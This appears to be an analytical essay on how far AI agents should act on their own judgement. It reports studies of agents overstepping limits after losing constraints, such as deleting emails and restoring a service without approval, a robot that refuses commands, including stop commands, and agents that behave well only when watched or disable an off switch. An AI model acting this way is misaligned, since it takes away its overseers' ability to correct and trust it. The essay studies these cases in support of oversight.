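Mission command needs a clear purpose and subordinates whose judgement the commander knows, and it can fail badly when either is missing. In June 1863 the Confederate general Robert E. Lee gave his cavalry commander, Jeb Stuart, orders that left him free to ride around the Union army. Stuart did so, lost touch with Lee for about a week, and reached Gettysburg on the second day of the battle. Meanwhile, Lee had to advance without most of his scouts. Historians still argue over whether Stuart exceeded his orders, which suggests that the orders were unclear.

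Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009), built a robot that weighed obeying orders against achieving the goal those orders were meant to serve. They recruited ten Indiana University students with no experience of robotics. Each student led a two-member team with the robot on an imaginary planet. The student looked for boxes of a particular colour, which stood for rock formations, and "measured" each one by multiplying two-digit numbers on paper. The robot had to find a place where the planet's interference was weak enough to send the results to a spacecraft. Each run lasted four minutes and failed if the team had not transmitted the results by then.

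The robot had three goals: to obey commands, to find a transmission point, and to transmit the data. It gave each goal a priority:

priority = importance × urgency

Importance was the expected benefit minus the costs. Urgency stayed constant for obeying commands but rose steadily for the other two goals as the deadline approached. Obedience had an importance of 1,200 and an urgency of 0.5, so its priority, the product of the two, was always 600. Transmission had an importance of 1,600, and its urgency rose from 0 to 0.46 over the 240 seconds of the run. Its priority passed 600 after about 195 seconds, and from then on the robot would start transmitting without an order. The robot had already begun searching for a transmission point at 150 seconds. If the student then gave a command that conflicted with the search, the robot refused and explained why.

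Each student did three runs with this robot and three with one that acted only on commands. The researchers varied which came first and didn't tell the students how the two differed.

| Average per student | Robot could take the initiative | Robot waited for commands |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions, out of 3 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Measurements completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Measurements correct | 4.5 | 3.5 |
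| Commands given | 54.4 | 79.9 |
| "Helpful" (1 to 9) | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| "Acted like a member of the team" (1 to 9) | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| "Appeared to disobey my commands" (1 to 9) | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The gain in transmissions is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gain in accuracy is much less certain. Schermerhorn and Scheutz report a p-value of 0.08 for it, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.17.

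In the last row, the robot refused commands from nine of the ten students, yet the students rated it no more disobedient than the robot that always complied. They may not have minded a refusal that came with a reason and helped the team, or they may have been too busy multiplying to notice.

The experiment also favored the robot, whose initiative was always useful because the designers knew when the deadline was and which actions would meet it. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned to study "incompetent autonomy", in which the robot's decisions would harm the team. They expected that people might be less forgiving of a robot in the same room than of a symbol on a screen.

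A more serious problem is that the formula ranks obedience as one goal among several, so any other goal that becomes urgent enough will outrank it, even when the command is to stop. The robot's prepared replies included an apology for being unable to stop just then. That is harmless in a simulated room, but a designer of a heavier robot would want to keep the stop command out of the ranking. The off-switch game addresses the separate problem of whether an agent has any reason of its own to accept such a command.

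### Working out the missing instruction

The robot in this experiment did not try to guess what its leader would have said. An agent that makes such a guess has to start with evidence of what the person wants. The overnight agent knows why the employee wants the files moved and what she told it about other folders. It may also have records of how she settled similar clashes, and it can see who edited each contract and when. A rule she wrote for this job should count for more than a habit of hers that the agent has noticed.

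The agent then has to consider several things she might say, with a probability for each. Suppose it concludes that there is a 70 per cent chance she would tell it to overwrite the folder on the new server. The obvious next step is to do what she would most probably say, and that would be a mistake. With the earlier values, overwriting is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 400 = −113

Keeping both folders gains 7 if the agent has read her wishes correctly and loses 5 if it hasn't, so it is worth

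0.7 × 7 − 0.3 × 5 = 3.4

She would probably not have chosen to keep both, but keeping both is much better because she can still get what she wanted in the morning. Overwriting would be the better choice only if the agent were more than 99.2 per cent sure. The preference for reversible steps follows from the uncertainty and the stakes, so it doesn't need a separate rule, though a designer who doubts the agent's probabilities may want to add one.

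Afterwards the agent should report what it found, what it assumed she wanted, what it did and how to undo it. This report should go at the top of the morning's message, because being able to undo the action only helps her if she learns of it in time. If her colleagues spend a week editing both copies of a contract, for example, keeping both is no longer easy to undo. She can also respond to the report with her actual answer, which the agent can use as evidence in the next clash.

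Inference fails when the evidence is thin or misleading, or when the agent does not consider a possibility, such as a legal duty to keep every signed version.

### Whether silence can give permission

When an agent can't reach its controller and has to guess what she wants, its guess may be biased toward its own wishes. Developers train agents to finish tasks, so an agent with a strong tendency to finish may conclude that she would probably say "go ahead" only because of that tendency. Nobody corrects this bias while she is out of reach.

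Probability theory gives a partial test. If the network is down, the employee will be silent whether she would have said yes or no, so by Bayes' rule her silence should not change the agent's probabilities. An agent that is 70 per cent sure of her approval at two o'clock and 95 per cent sure at five, with no new evidence, has made a mistake. Silence can be evidence when the agent knows that she has read a message saying "I will overwrite this at six unless you object", though even then she may have been about to reply.

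This test detects a guess that drifts, but not one that was biased from the start. To detect that initial bias, a developer could take past decisions, hide the controller's answers, have the agent guess them, and check which way its wrong guesses lean. If they mostly lean towards finishing the job or using more access, the objection is right about that agent. If they scatter evenly, the agent is just inaccurate, which is easier to allow for.

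Neither test helps while she is asleep, so the stronger reply to the objection is that permission must be fixed in advance. The agent may use its guess about her wishes to choose among actions within its scope, or to hold back from an allowed action she would probably regret, but not to widen that scope. If it wasn't allowed to overwrite contracts while she was awake, it still isn't allowed to while she sleeps, however confident it becomes about what she wants.

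This prevents some good actions. If the old server began to overheat, the agent might correctly infer that she would want it shut down but still lack permission to do it. She can reduce this loss by granting emergency powers in advance, but only for emergencies she foresees. The loss is probably worth accepting for most irreversible actions, because a biased agent and an honest one would both report that she would have agreed.

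### Discretion within fixed limits

Spacecraft engineers have little choice but to work this way. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so a driver on Earth would see a rock in the rover's path too late to stop.

In May 1999, NASA tested Remote Agent, a program that let the probe Deep Space 1 plan for itself. A planner turned a list of goals into a schedule, an executive carried out the schedule, and a diagnostic part compared the spacecraft's behaviour with a model of how it should behave. Controllers simulated several faults, including a camera that would not switch off and a thruster valve stuck shut, and Remote Agent worked around them. The ordinary flight software stayed in place underneath, and controllers could switch the experiment off.

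They needed that option about a day into the test, when the program failed to turn off the ion engine on schedule. A timing fault that had not appeared in ground testing had left one part of the program waiting for a signal that would never come. The controllers stopped the experiment, worked out what had happened, and completed the remaining objectives in a six-hour run a few days later. Limits on what Remote Agent could do would not have prevented this failure, because the program had failed to act.

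The Perseverance rover now chooses its own route on every long drive. Engineers choose the destination, mark areas it must avoid and set limits such as how far it may tilt. The rover photographs the ground ahead, works out which paths stay within the limits, and picks one. If it finds none, it stops and waits for the next message from Earth. Its engineers reported in 2023 that this system had assessed 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres the rover covered in its first Martian year, and that the longest stretch without human review was 699.9 metres. The Opportunity rover drove 2.4 kilometres this way in 14 years.

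Such a policy needs limits that the agent can check for itself. A rover can measure its tilt, but "Don't do anything the company would regret" is much harder to measure, and an agent given that limit again has to infer what its controller would say. The limits must also still be available when the agent needs them. A rover's software stores its maximum tilt as a number that driving doesn't erase, but a language-model agent often keeps its limits in the same working text as everything else, where they can be lost.

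### When the limits drop out of the agent's memory

Summer Yue's email agent apparently lost her instruction not to act without her approval partway through its task. In September 2026, Ying, Wu and colleagues tested how much damage such a loss does and what else has to go wrong, in *The Missing Boundary*.

The researchers gave five language models ordinary office and engineering jobs in a simulated environment. Every job had a permitted way to finish, report a problem or ask for approval, and nobody tried to trick the agent. The researchers varied three things. For goal pressure, they added a deadline or some other urgency. For missing constraints, they replaced the agent's history partway through with a summary that kept the goal and the progress but left out what the agent must not do. For opportunity, they made a forbidden action available after the agent had completed the permitted steps.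 A run counted as loss of control only if the agent did something unauthorised and it took effect, so blocked attempts did not count.

The first experiment used six kinds of job and all eight combinations of the three factors, for 1,200 runs. The table shows how often agents lost control, averaged over high and low pressure.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
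| Constraints still in the agent's context | 0% | 9.3% |
| Constraints missing | 0% | 55.0% |

The zeros in the first column follow from the design, since an agent can't take a forbidden action that isn't available. In the second column, losing the constraints raised the rate about sixfold. Pressure had a smaller effect. With constraints missing and a forbidden action available, it raised the rate from 49.3 to 60.7 per cent. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose by nearly 27 points under pressure, while MiniMax M2.7's fell by almost 7, a drop that could easily be noise with 30 runs in each condition.

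Ying and colleagues then took ten new kinds of job, such as issuing refunds and rotating passwords, and ran them only under the worst combination. Agents lost control in 62 per cent of 250 runs, ranging from 30 per cent for the best model to 92 per cent for the worst. When they repeated the jobs with the constraints left in place, no agent lost control in another 250 runs. On four jobs used to test whether summarising itself did harm, agents never lost control when the summary kept the constraints, but did in 87 per cent of runs when it left them out.

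In one example, the operator asked the agent to plan how to return a failed service to an earlier version, but not to carry out the plan, and to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check failed. The check failed. An agent whose summary had lost the prohibition decided that restoring the earlier version was warranted, and did so. With the prohibition in the summary, the same model reported the failed check and asked the owner for permission. In an email job much like Yue's, an agent that had lost the order to wait for confirmation deleted three messages.

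The summaries offer a simpler explanation for these agents' actions than the idea that they filled in missing instructions with their own preferences. In the failed-service job, the summary included the aim of recovering the service and the fact that an earlier version was available. Someone who knew only that might well conclude that the operator wanted the earlier version restored. The agents had little evidence of a limit and no sign that any evidence was missing. Some still behaved well. In a moderation job, one model asked for approval even though its summary omitted the order not to suspend accounts, while another model with the same summary suspended five. An agent can therefore treat a serious action as needing permission even when it remembers no rule about it.

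The experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers removed the constraints on purpose. Real summarising software may keep them most of the time. The forbidden action also appeared just when it would be most useful, which makes the test harsher than many real jobs.

Agents that could still read their constraints never broke them in the ten later jobs, but in the first six they did so in 28 of 300 runs when they had the chance. Keeping the constraints in memory removes most of the danger, but not all of it.

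Ying and colleagues recommend that software keep an agent's authorised scope, prohibitions, stopping conditions and approval requirements as permanent records, and compress only the rest of its history. This takes few resources and should prevent most of these failures. It would not have prevented the failures in 28 runs, and for those the controller has to limit what the agent is able to do. If the overnight agent's account on the new server can create folders but not overwrite them, the contracts are safe whether or not the agent remembers why it shouldn't overwrite them.

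## How trust is earned and turned into permission

If the overnight agent's account cannot overwrite anything, the employee can let it work on the contracts unsupervised without trusting its judgement about them. But that limit also blocks every good overwrite, so she may want to lift it once the agent has proved reliable. To do that, she has to decide what counts as proof and how much permission it justifies.

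### Trust in the agent and confidence in the result

A person can doubt an agent and still be confident that its work will turn out well. *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2002) defines trust in the strict sense as a belief that the agent itself is competent and willing to do the job. The paper's broader term, "global trust", means enough confidence to rely on the agent, and part of that confidence can come from checks and guarantees.

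Suppose an agent gets 2 actions in 100 wrong. If a controller reviews them all and catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones, only 1 action in 500 does harm. She can be much more confident in the result, though she trusts the agent itself no more than before. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore argue that control opposes strict trust, since someone who fully trusts an agent has no reason to check it, but also completes it, since checking lets someone with less trust still use the agent.

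Control also requires the controller to trust the checks, or whoever carries them out, and to trust the agent to behave while someone is monitoring it. If 1 action in 50 is wrong, and she thinks she catches 90 per cent of wrong actions but catches only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did, then about 1 action in 58 does harm when she expects 1 in 500. Because she overestimates the checks, she may give the agent jobs that she would never have given it without them.

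Falcone and Castelfranchi add that control can change the agent, and so raise or lower strict trust. A bookkeeper who expects an audit may keep better accounts, and an AI agent that is told the reason for a refusal may make a better second attempt. But many of Falk and Kosfeld's participants gave less once the principal had set a minimum. The effect depends on the circumstances, so a controller has to find out how her own agent responds.

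Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, describes trust as a way of saving work. The less a person trusts an agent, the more often they check what it is doing, and with complete trust they don't check at all. In his model, the rate of checking rises with the square root of the agent's shortfall in trustworthiness, after subtracting the risk the person is willing to accept. Four times the remaining shortfall therefore calls for twice as much checking. Burgess borrows the square root from the physics of kinetic energy, so it is a modelling choice, not a measurement. The model still shows that evidence of her agent's trustworthiness would let the employee check it less often.

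### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has settled n clashes between folders without a mistake. Assume that each clash had the same chance q of going wrong, whatever happened in the others. The chance of such a clean run was

(1 − q)^n

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for q gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

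q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean trials, the employee can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 per cent. If the rate were any higher, the chance of a run this clean would have been less than 5 per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating programs that learn by trial and error, uses the same formula at 90 per cent confidence, where about 45 clean runs are enough to show a failure rate below 5 per cent.

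By the act-or-ask inequality, an agent with a perfect controller should act without asking only when its failure rate is below c/L, where c is the loss from asking and L is the loss from a wrong action. Together, the two results show how long a clean record must be before the agent should stop asking. The table sets c at 1 and assumes the agent meets ten clashes a night.

| Loss from a wrong action (L) | Failure rate must be below | Clean trials needed | Time to collect them |
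|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 400 | 1,200 | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 82 years |

An agent can still earn permission after one failure, but the first row then requires about 1,900 trials instead of 1,200. The employee must also keep the failure in the count, because if she restarts from zero after each mistake, an unreliable agent will eventually produce a clean run by luck.

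An imperfect controller makes the standard easier to meet. With the attentive employee from the earlier example, who catches 90 per cent of errors, the agent needs about 900 clean trials before acting is better than asking her. The inattentive employee's approval adds so little that about 135 trials are enough, even though the agent is no safer.

Short tests also make it hard to tell a good agent from a fair one. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested robot skills over 100 attempts and failed any skill if the robot had to abort even once for safety. A skill that really aborts 1 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of passing, and one that aborts 3 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance. One version of a skill for placing a phone on a stand passed with no aborts and another failed with one, a difference that luck could easily produce. When the researchers ran four borderline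 skills on 300 new layouts, the abort rates were about zero, about 1 per cent, and 3 to 4 per cent, so at least one of the original failures was probably bad luck.

Before using the formula, the employee has to decide what counts as a trial. Copied files don't count as trials of settling clashes, and a thousand clashes are not independent if they all came from one folder with the same naming scheme. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found the same problem in AI developers' published safety results. One developer had run a single task many times, while another had counted tasks and allowed thirty attempts at each. Neither number can go directly into a formula for independent trials. A reported failure rate of 0 per cent is even less useful without the number of trials, since it could mean no failures in ten or, after rounding, a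 few in a thousand.

### Disasters too rare to appear in a record

Ordinary use provides almost no evidence either way about serious and rare failures, and nobody will wait 82 years for enough evidence to let an agent overwrite a folder. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (August 2026) unintentionally illustrates the lack of evidence. The study made a tool fail at random at eight different rates and recorded how language models reacted. It included 90 runs of 50 trials each at the three lowest rates, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the tool never failed in any of them. Someone watching one of those runs could not have told which of the three rates applied, or whether the tool could fail at all.

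*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states this point as a theorem about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. For any limit on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. The theorem applies to whatever event the testers count. If they also count borderline cases, the counted events become more frequent, so the same number of trials can reveal more. The employee could likewise count near misses, such as an overwrite that the agent proposed and then withdrew, though she would need reason to think that near misses and disasters have the same causes.

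She can also create the dangerous situation on purpose. Suppose she fears what happened to the developer whose agent followed disguised links and deleted his live files. She could build a disposable copy of the server, plant such a link in 300 jobs, and see what the agent does. If it handles all 300 correctly, its failure rate when it meets a link is below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If no more than 1 real job in 1,000 contains such a link, the rate of this disaster is below

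1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

which meets the standard in the last row of the table with 300 trials instead of 300,000. The saving comes from two assumptions. She has to be right about how often the links occur, and the tests cover only the disaster she thought of.

Reducing the loss from a mistake can replace much of the evidence an agent would otherwise need. If the company takes a backup before the job starts, and restoring it brings the loss from a wrong overwrite down from 100,000 to 400, the agent needs 1,200 clean trials instead of 300,000. The backup has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, or the same mistake may delete both copies.

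### When the record comes from supervised work

An agent's record under supervision partly reflects the controller's work. If the agent proposes 1,000 actions and 20 of them are wrong, an attentive controller might stop 18. If she judged only by the results, she would see 2 mistakes and conclude that the agent makes a tenth as many as it does. To estimate how it would do alone, she has to include the proposals she rejected.

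The record also applies only to the conditions in which the agent earned it. Summer Yue's agent earned its record in a small test inbox. An update can also make a record inapplicable, because the developer may replace the model behind an agent while its name and permissions stay the same. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives statistical limits on what an agent can do in multi-step tasks, states its assumptions beside its results for a similar reason. It presents its reanalysis of a published evaluation as a calculation that holds only if those assumptions do.

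If the agent can tell when someone is watching, its record shows only how it behaves under observation, and adding more trials doesn't change that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers a model that works out that it is in a test and adopts one policy for the whole test. All the tests together can then reveal no more about the model's safety than that one policy does. Combining several kinds of test would normally provide independent evidence, but it doesn't help here because the results all depend on the same choice of policy.

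### Rules that turn trust into permission

A controller who has estimated an agent's trustworthiness still needs a rule for what the agent may do. Several proposals make permission depend on each action's risk. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security in language-model agents, scores an action on how confidential the data is, how irreversible the action is and how far its effects could spread. The highest of the three scores is the action's risk, and the agent may act only if its current trust score exceeds it. Because the rule uses the highest score rather than the average, permanently deleting a file still counts as risky even if the file was public and nothing else depended on it.

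Under such a rule, the overnight agent could earn permission to rename folders long before it could overwrite them. The rule's weakness is that a trust score of 0.8 and an irreversibility score of 0.7 have no common unit, whereas the c/L threshold compares a failure rate with actual losses. Somebody has to decide that the first score outweighs the second, and that decision largely determines what the agent may do.

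*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) gives each capability, such as writing a file or sending a message, its own trust threshold. The software recalculates the agent's trust at every step and withdraws a permission as soon as trust falls below its threshold. This keeps an agent from retaining access it earned under conditions that no longer hold. But it could also interrupt the agent halfway through a job, which is sometimes the most dangerous place to stop, as when a database is only half switched over.

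With a single threshold, an agent whose trust score hovers around it would keep gaining and losing the same permission. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) studies a policy with different thresholds for gaining a level of authority and keeping it. Two agents with the same score can then hold different levels of authority, depending on the level each held before. If the threshold for gaining authority is higher, a brief improvement is not enough to regain lost authority.

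### Learning from the controller's answers

These rules take the trust estimate as given. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, designed an agent that learns how much autonomy to use from the way a person responds to it. For each action in each situation, the agent can work at one of four levels:

| Level | What happens | What the agent can learn from |
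|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | A human does it | Nothing |
| 1: verified | The agent asks before acting | Approval or disapproval |
| 2: supervised | The agent acts while a human watches | An override, or no response |
| 3: unsupervised | The agent acts alone | Nothing |

The agent keeps updating its estimate of how likely each human response is. If people have approved 19 of its 20 requests to open a blue door, it treats approval as likely next time. It then plans the whole route to its goal at the lowest expected cost, which includes the human's effort, and chooses both an action and a level of autonomy for each step. If the human refuses a request, the agent stays where it was, but the cost of asking still counts. If the human overrides it, the agent ends up wherever the human takes it.

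A second component lists the autonomy levels that the agent may use in each situation. The designers make the list strict at first where failure would be serious and looser elsewhere. The agent cannot extend the list by itself. It sometimes tries a neighbouring level when its estimates suggest that level might have a lower cost, but it must first get a human's permission if the level is not on the list. Basich and colleagues call this gated exploration.

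They define an agent's competence as the level of autonomy that would cost least if the agent knew exactly how the human responds. This is usually the highest level the human will allow, but not always. For example, if a robot may cross a road under supervision but the supervisor takes the controls half the time, asking first could cost less.

Basich and colleagues prove that the agent eventually settles on this level for every action in every situation. The proof requires the human to answer the same question the same way nearly every time, following a fixed pattern. The agent must keep meeting every situation, and its estimates must converge. A path of neighbouring levels, all acceptable to the human, must also connect the agent's starting level to the one it should reach. For example, a manager who would accept unsupervised work but refuses to supervise could block an agent that has to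 pass through level 2 to reach level 3.

The design was tested in a simulation where a delivery robot had to cross a campus with busy crosswalks and doors whose colours meant different things in different buildings. At each obstacle, the robot had to start at level 0 or 1. The table shows how it divided its actions among the levels as it repeated one delivery.

| Delivery | No autonomy | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
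|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.5% | 45.8% | 0% | 41.7% |
| After 25 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| After 100 | 18.2% | 0% | 0% | 81.8% |
| After 150 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

After about 275 responses from the human, the robot had learned which obstacles to hand over and which to deal with alone, and it had stopped asking. When the deliveries varied, it needed about 375 responses, over 450 deliveries, to choose the right level almost everywhere on the campus. In a second simulation, a driverless car learned to pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane. At first it asked permission before pulling out, then relied on a human to take over once it was in the lane, where it could not safely stop and wait for an answer. After fewer than 60 responses, it did the whole manoeuvre unsupervised.

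Sixty responses is a very small number for a manoeuvre that can kill people. Even if all sixty had been approvals of the same move, they would show only that the failure rate was below 5 per cent. The experiment shows that the car quickly learned which level the human would accept at the least cost, but not whether the human was right to accept it.

Basich and colleagues acknowledge that their "competence" belongs to the human and the agent together, so the system can be only as competent as the human believes it to be. They mention the risk that a human who understands the agent poorly will hold it back, but the opposite error is more dangerous. If the human approves nearly everything because she is tired of being asked, the agent learns that asking her is unnecessary and requests more autonomy, which she will probably approve too. At level 3 it then receives no responses, so nothing in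 the model would teach it that it had gone too far. A safer version would keep sending her a random sample of unsupervised actions for review, and would learn from the outcomes of its actions as well as from her answers.

### How users extend trust

In records of real use, people give an agent more freedom as they get used to it, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. Users with about ten sessions interrupt it in 5 per cent of turns (a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work), and the most experienced users do so in about 9 per cent.

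The longest 0.1 per cent of turns also grew, from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that it came partly from users and not only from better models. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is at the task. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Its staff's sessions fit that account. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

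Interruptions could rise, though, even if nobody watched more closely. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, and a refusal doesn't count as an interruption. Once she turns approvals off, she can stop the agent mid-task only by interrupting it. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also attempt harder jobs that need more correction. Seventeen per cent of the interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder, a technology news site, concludes from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". These users still let about 91 per cent of turns run without interruption.

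Users with 750 sessions are also unusual. The data covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so these users averaged around five sessions a day, and anyone who had a very bad experience with the agent would probably have left before reaching 750. Even a user who had no disasters in 750 sessions could be confident only that they happen less than once in 250. That may be good enough for code with a backup, but not for deleting the only copy of something.

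Some of the added autonomy may not reflect trust. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, a person was involved in 87 per cent of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. If people gave agents freedom in proportion to their reliability, one would expect more human involvement in complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. If so, people give agents more autonomy because supervising them takes too much effort.

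The agent also affects the outcome by stopping to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of its stops and sought approval before an action in 11 per cent. A user can reasonably supervise less if the agent raises the difficult decisions itself. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and the tests in *AM-Bench* support that caution, since agents there rarely asked about unstated limits.

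Better evidence of calibration comes from comparing users by how well they know the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction when the user was an expert on the task, and about 5 when the user was a novice. About 15 per cent of novices' sessions ended in success verified by evidence such as passing tests, and experts' sessions did so about twice as often. So the people who delegated most per instruction were, on the whole, those best able to say clearly what they wanted and judge the result. But Claude itself rated the users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by who corrected whom, and a session that goes badly may make its user look less expert.

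The clearest evidence of habit is the falling catch rate among Anthropic's testers. Anthropic also takes users' high approval rate as a sign that many of them approve requests by reflex. Habit can coexist with earned trust, since a user may have good reasons to trust an agent with routine work and still have stopped reading its other requests. To separate the two, a researcher would need each user's permissions for each type of action and the agent's error rate on that type. Neither of Anthropic's usage studies has both.

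People do distinguish between types of action when an agent is new to them. The 20 students whom Pochampally and colleagues observed with OpenClaw rated their trust in it after each task:

| Task | Trust (1 to 5) | Wanted it to ask first (1 to 5) | Judged successful (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.80 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.70 |
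| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 | 4.70 |
| Plan a schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 4.30 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 | 4.80 |

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people set trust task by task, not once for the whole agent. They attribute the lower trust in the email task to the email being irreversible and visible to another person. The last column shows that the students also thought the agent did the email worst, so poorer work may explain some of the lower trust. The demand for approval is harder to explain that way, because one student had told the agent to send the email once it was written and still thought it should have stopped for a review.

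The assignment check fits Falcone and Castelfranchi's distinction well. The stakes were high, but the agent only recommended a file, and students wrote that they would check it themselves before submitting. They could therefore be confident in the result without much strict trust in the agent. The email had no further check after the agent's own judgement. The students' responses can't reflect habit, because they had never used OpenClaw before, or trust based on a track record, because they saw each task only once.

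### Choosing agents for their dispositions

The methods described so far manage an agent through limits that its controller relaxes as evidence comes in. An alternative is to choose agents that value honesty, openness and cooperation for their own sake, and then manage them much less. People face this choice with AI agents, and so do AI agents themselves, because they often hand part of a job to another agent, called a subagent.

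A managed subagent works inside a fixed area. The agent above it can inspect it, change it or shut it down, and may keep some options out of its reach. An unmanaged subagent pursues its aims however it sees fit. Most arrangements fall somewhere in between. Management is useful when plans change. If the overnight agent sends a subagent to free up space on the new server and then decides to use a different server, it needs the subagent to stop rather than keep deleting things because that was its goal.

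The case against close management is that it blocks far more than it needs to, so the subagent keeps running into refusals. Because it can't predict them, it can't make long plans. An agent that cooperates willingly needs no such barriers, so neither side loses anything. Burgess makes the related claim that agents of all kinds are more likely to keep to constraints they have accepted voluntarily than to ones imposed on them. That is plausible for people and organisations, but it matters less for software when the constraint doesn't depend on cooperation, as when an account has no permission to overwrite files.

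The main objection is that dispositions are hard to verify. Burgess's theory assumes that no agent can observe another's interior, so each must judge others by what they do. This is a little too strong for AI models, because developers can examine a model's internal workings. But they cannot yet reliably tell from those workings whether the model will cooperate in a new situation. They still have to rely on its behaviour, which reveals a bad disposition only if the model sometimes acts on it.

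Suppose 1 in 100 candidate agents is uncooperative. If an uncooperative agent reveals itself in 1 per cent of trials, it has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 of them, so an agent that passes all 300 has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being uncooperative. But if uncooperative agents misbehave only when nobody is watching, they all pass, and the chance stays at 1 in 100 however many trials the controller runs. Selection could even make matters worse if developers repeatedly adjust their agents until they pass, because the resulting agents may be good at passing trials without being cooperative.

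A good disposition is also only half of strict trust, which requires competence as well. The agent that deleted the developer's live files showed no sign of wanting to harm him, but it failed to notice the links, and being more cooperative would not have made it notice them. A controller who has selected carefully for disposition could therefore drop some of the checks against deliberate misconduct, but she would still need the ones that catch mistakes, and these are often the same checks.

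## Why an agent would accept control, and how much oversight is then needed

A check can catch an agent's mistakes only if the agent submits to it. An agent with broad enough access could act without asking, or disable whatever its controller would use to stop it. Even without a survival instinct, it might do so to achieve its goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and the same is true of almost any other goal.

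Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without working against it. A controller can partly make up for a lack of corrigibility with locks and limited access. Researchers have also looked for designs in which accepting control serves the agent's own goal.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to its human controller, where U may be positive or negative. The robot can act without waiting for the controller, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the controller to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the action happens, both score U; otherwise, both score 0. The controller knows U, but the robot knows only how likely each value is.

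Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise, and the controller never makes a mistake. The robot's options are then worth:

acting = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

asking = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

switching itself off = 0

Asking is worth 3 more than acting because the controller stops exactly the actions that would lose 10. Asking loses nothing in the original game. If asking takes attention and time, the robot should still ask as long as the resulting loss is less than 3.

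Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a controller, asking is never worse than the alternatives, so a robot of this kind has no reason to disable its off switch. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad.

The result depends on the controller pressing the switch for a reason. If lightning shut the robot down half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth half of 4, less than acting at once. The robot would therefore protect itself against lightning but not against its controller, whose decision to press the switch is evidence that the action is bad.

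### A fallible controller and a confident agent

Now suppose the controller gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e

This is the act-or-ask calculation with equal stakes on both sides. If asking is free, it beats acting when e is below 0.3. With equal stakes, the general condition is that the controller must be wrong less often than the agent, so a more confident agent has less reason to ask:

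| Agent's probability of being right | Acting | Asking a perfect controller | Highest error rate at which asking is as good as acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain of its values gains nothing by asking its controller, and does worse by asking if the controller ever errs. Sometimes it is right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child should not have an off switch. But an agent that is wrongly certain would also decide not to ask. Overconfidence is therefore especially dangerous, because the agent bypasses the person who could have corrected it.

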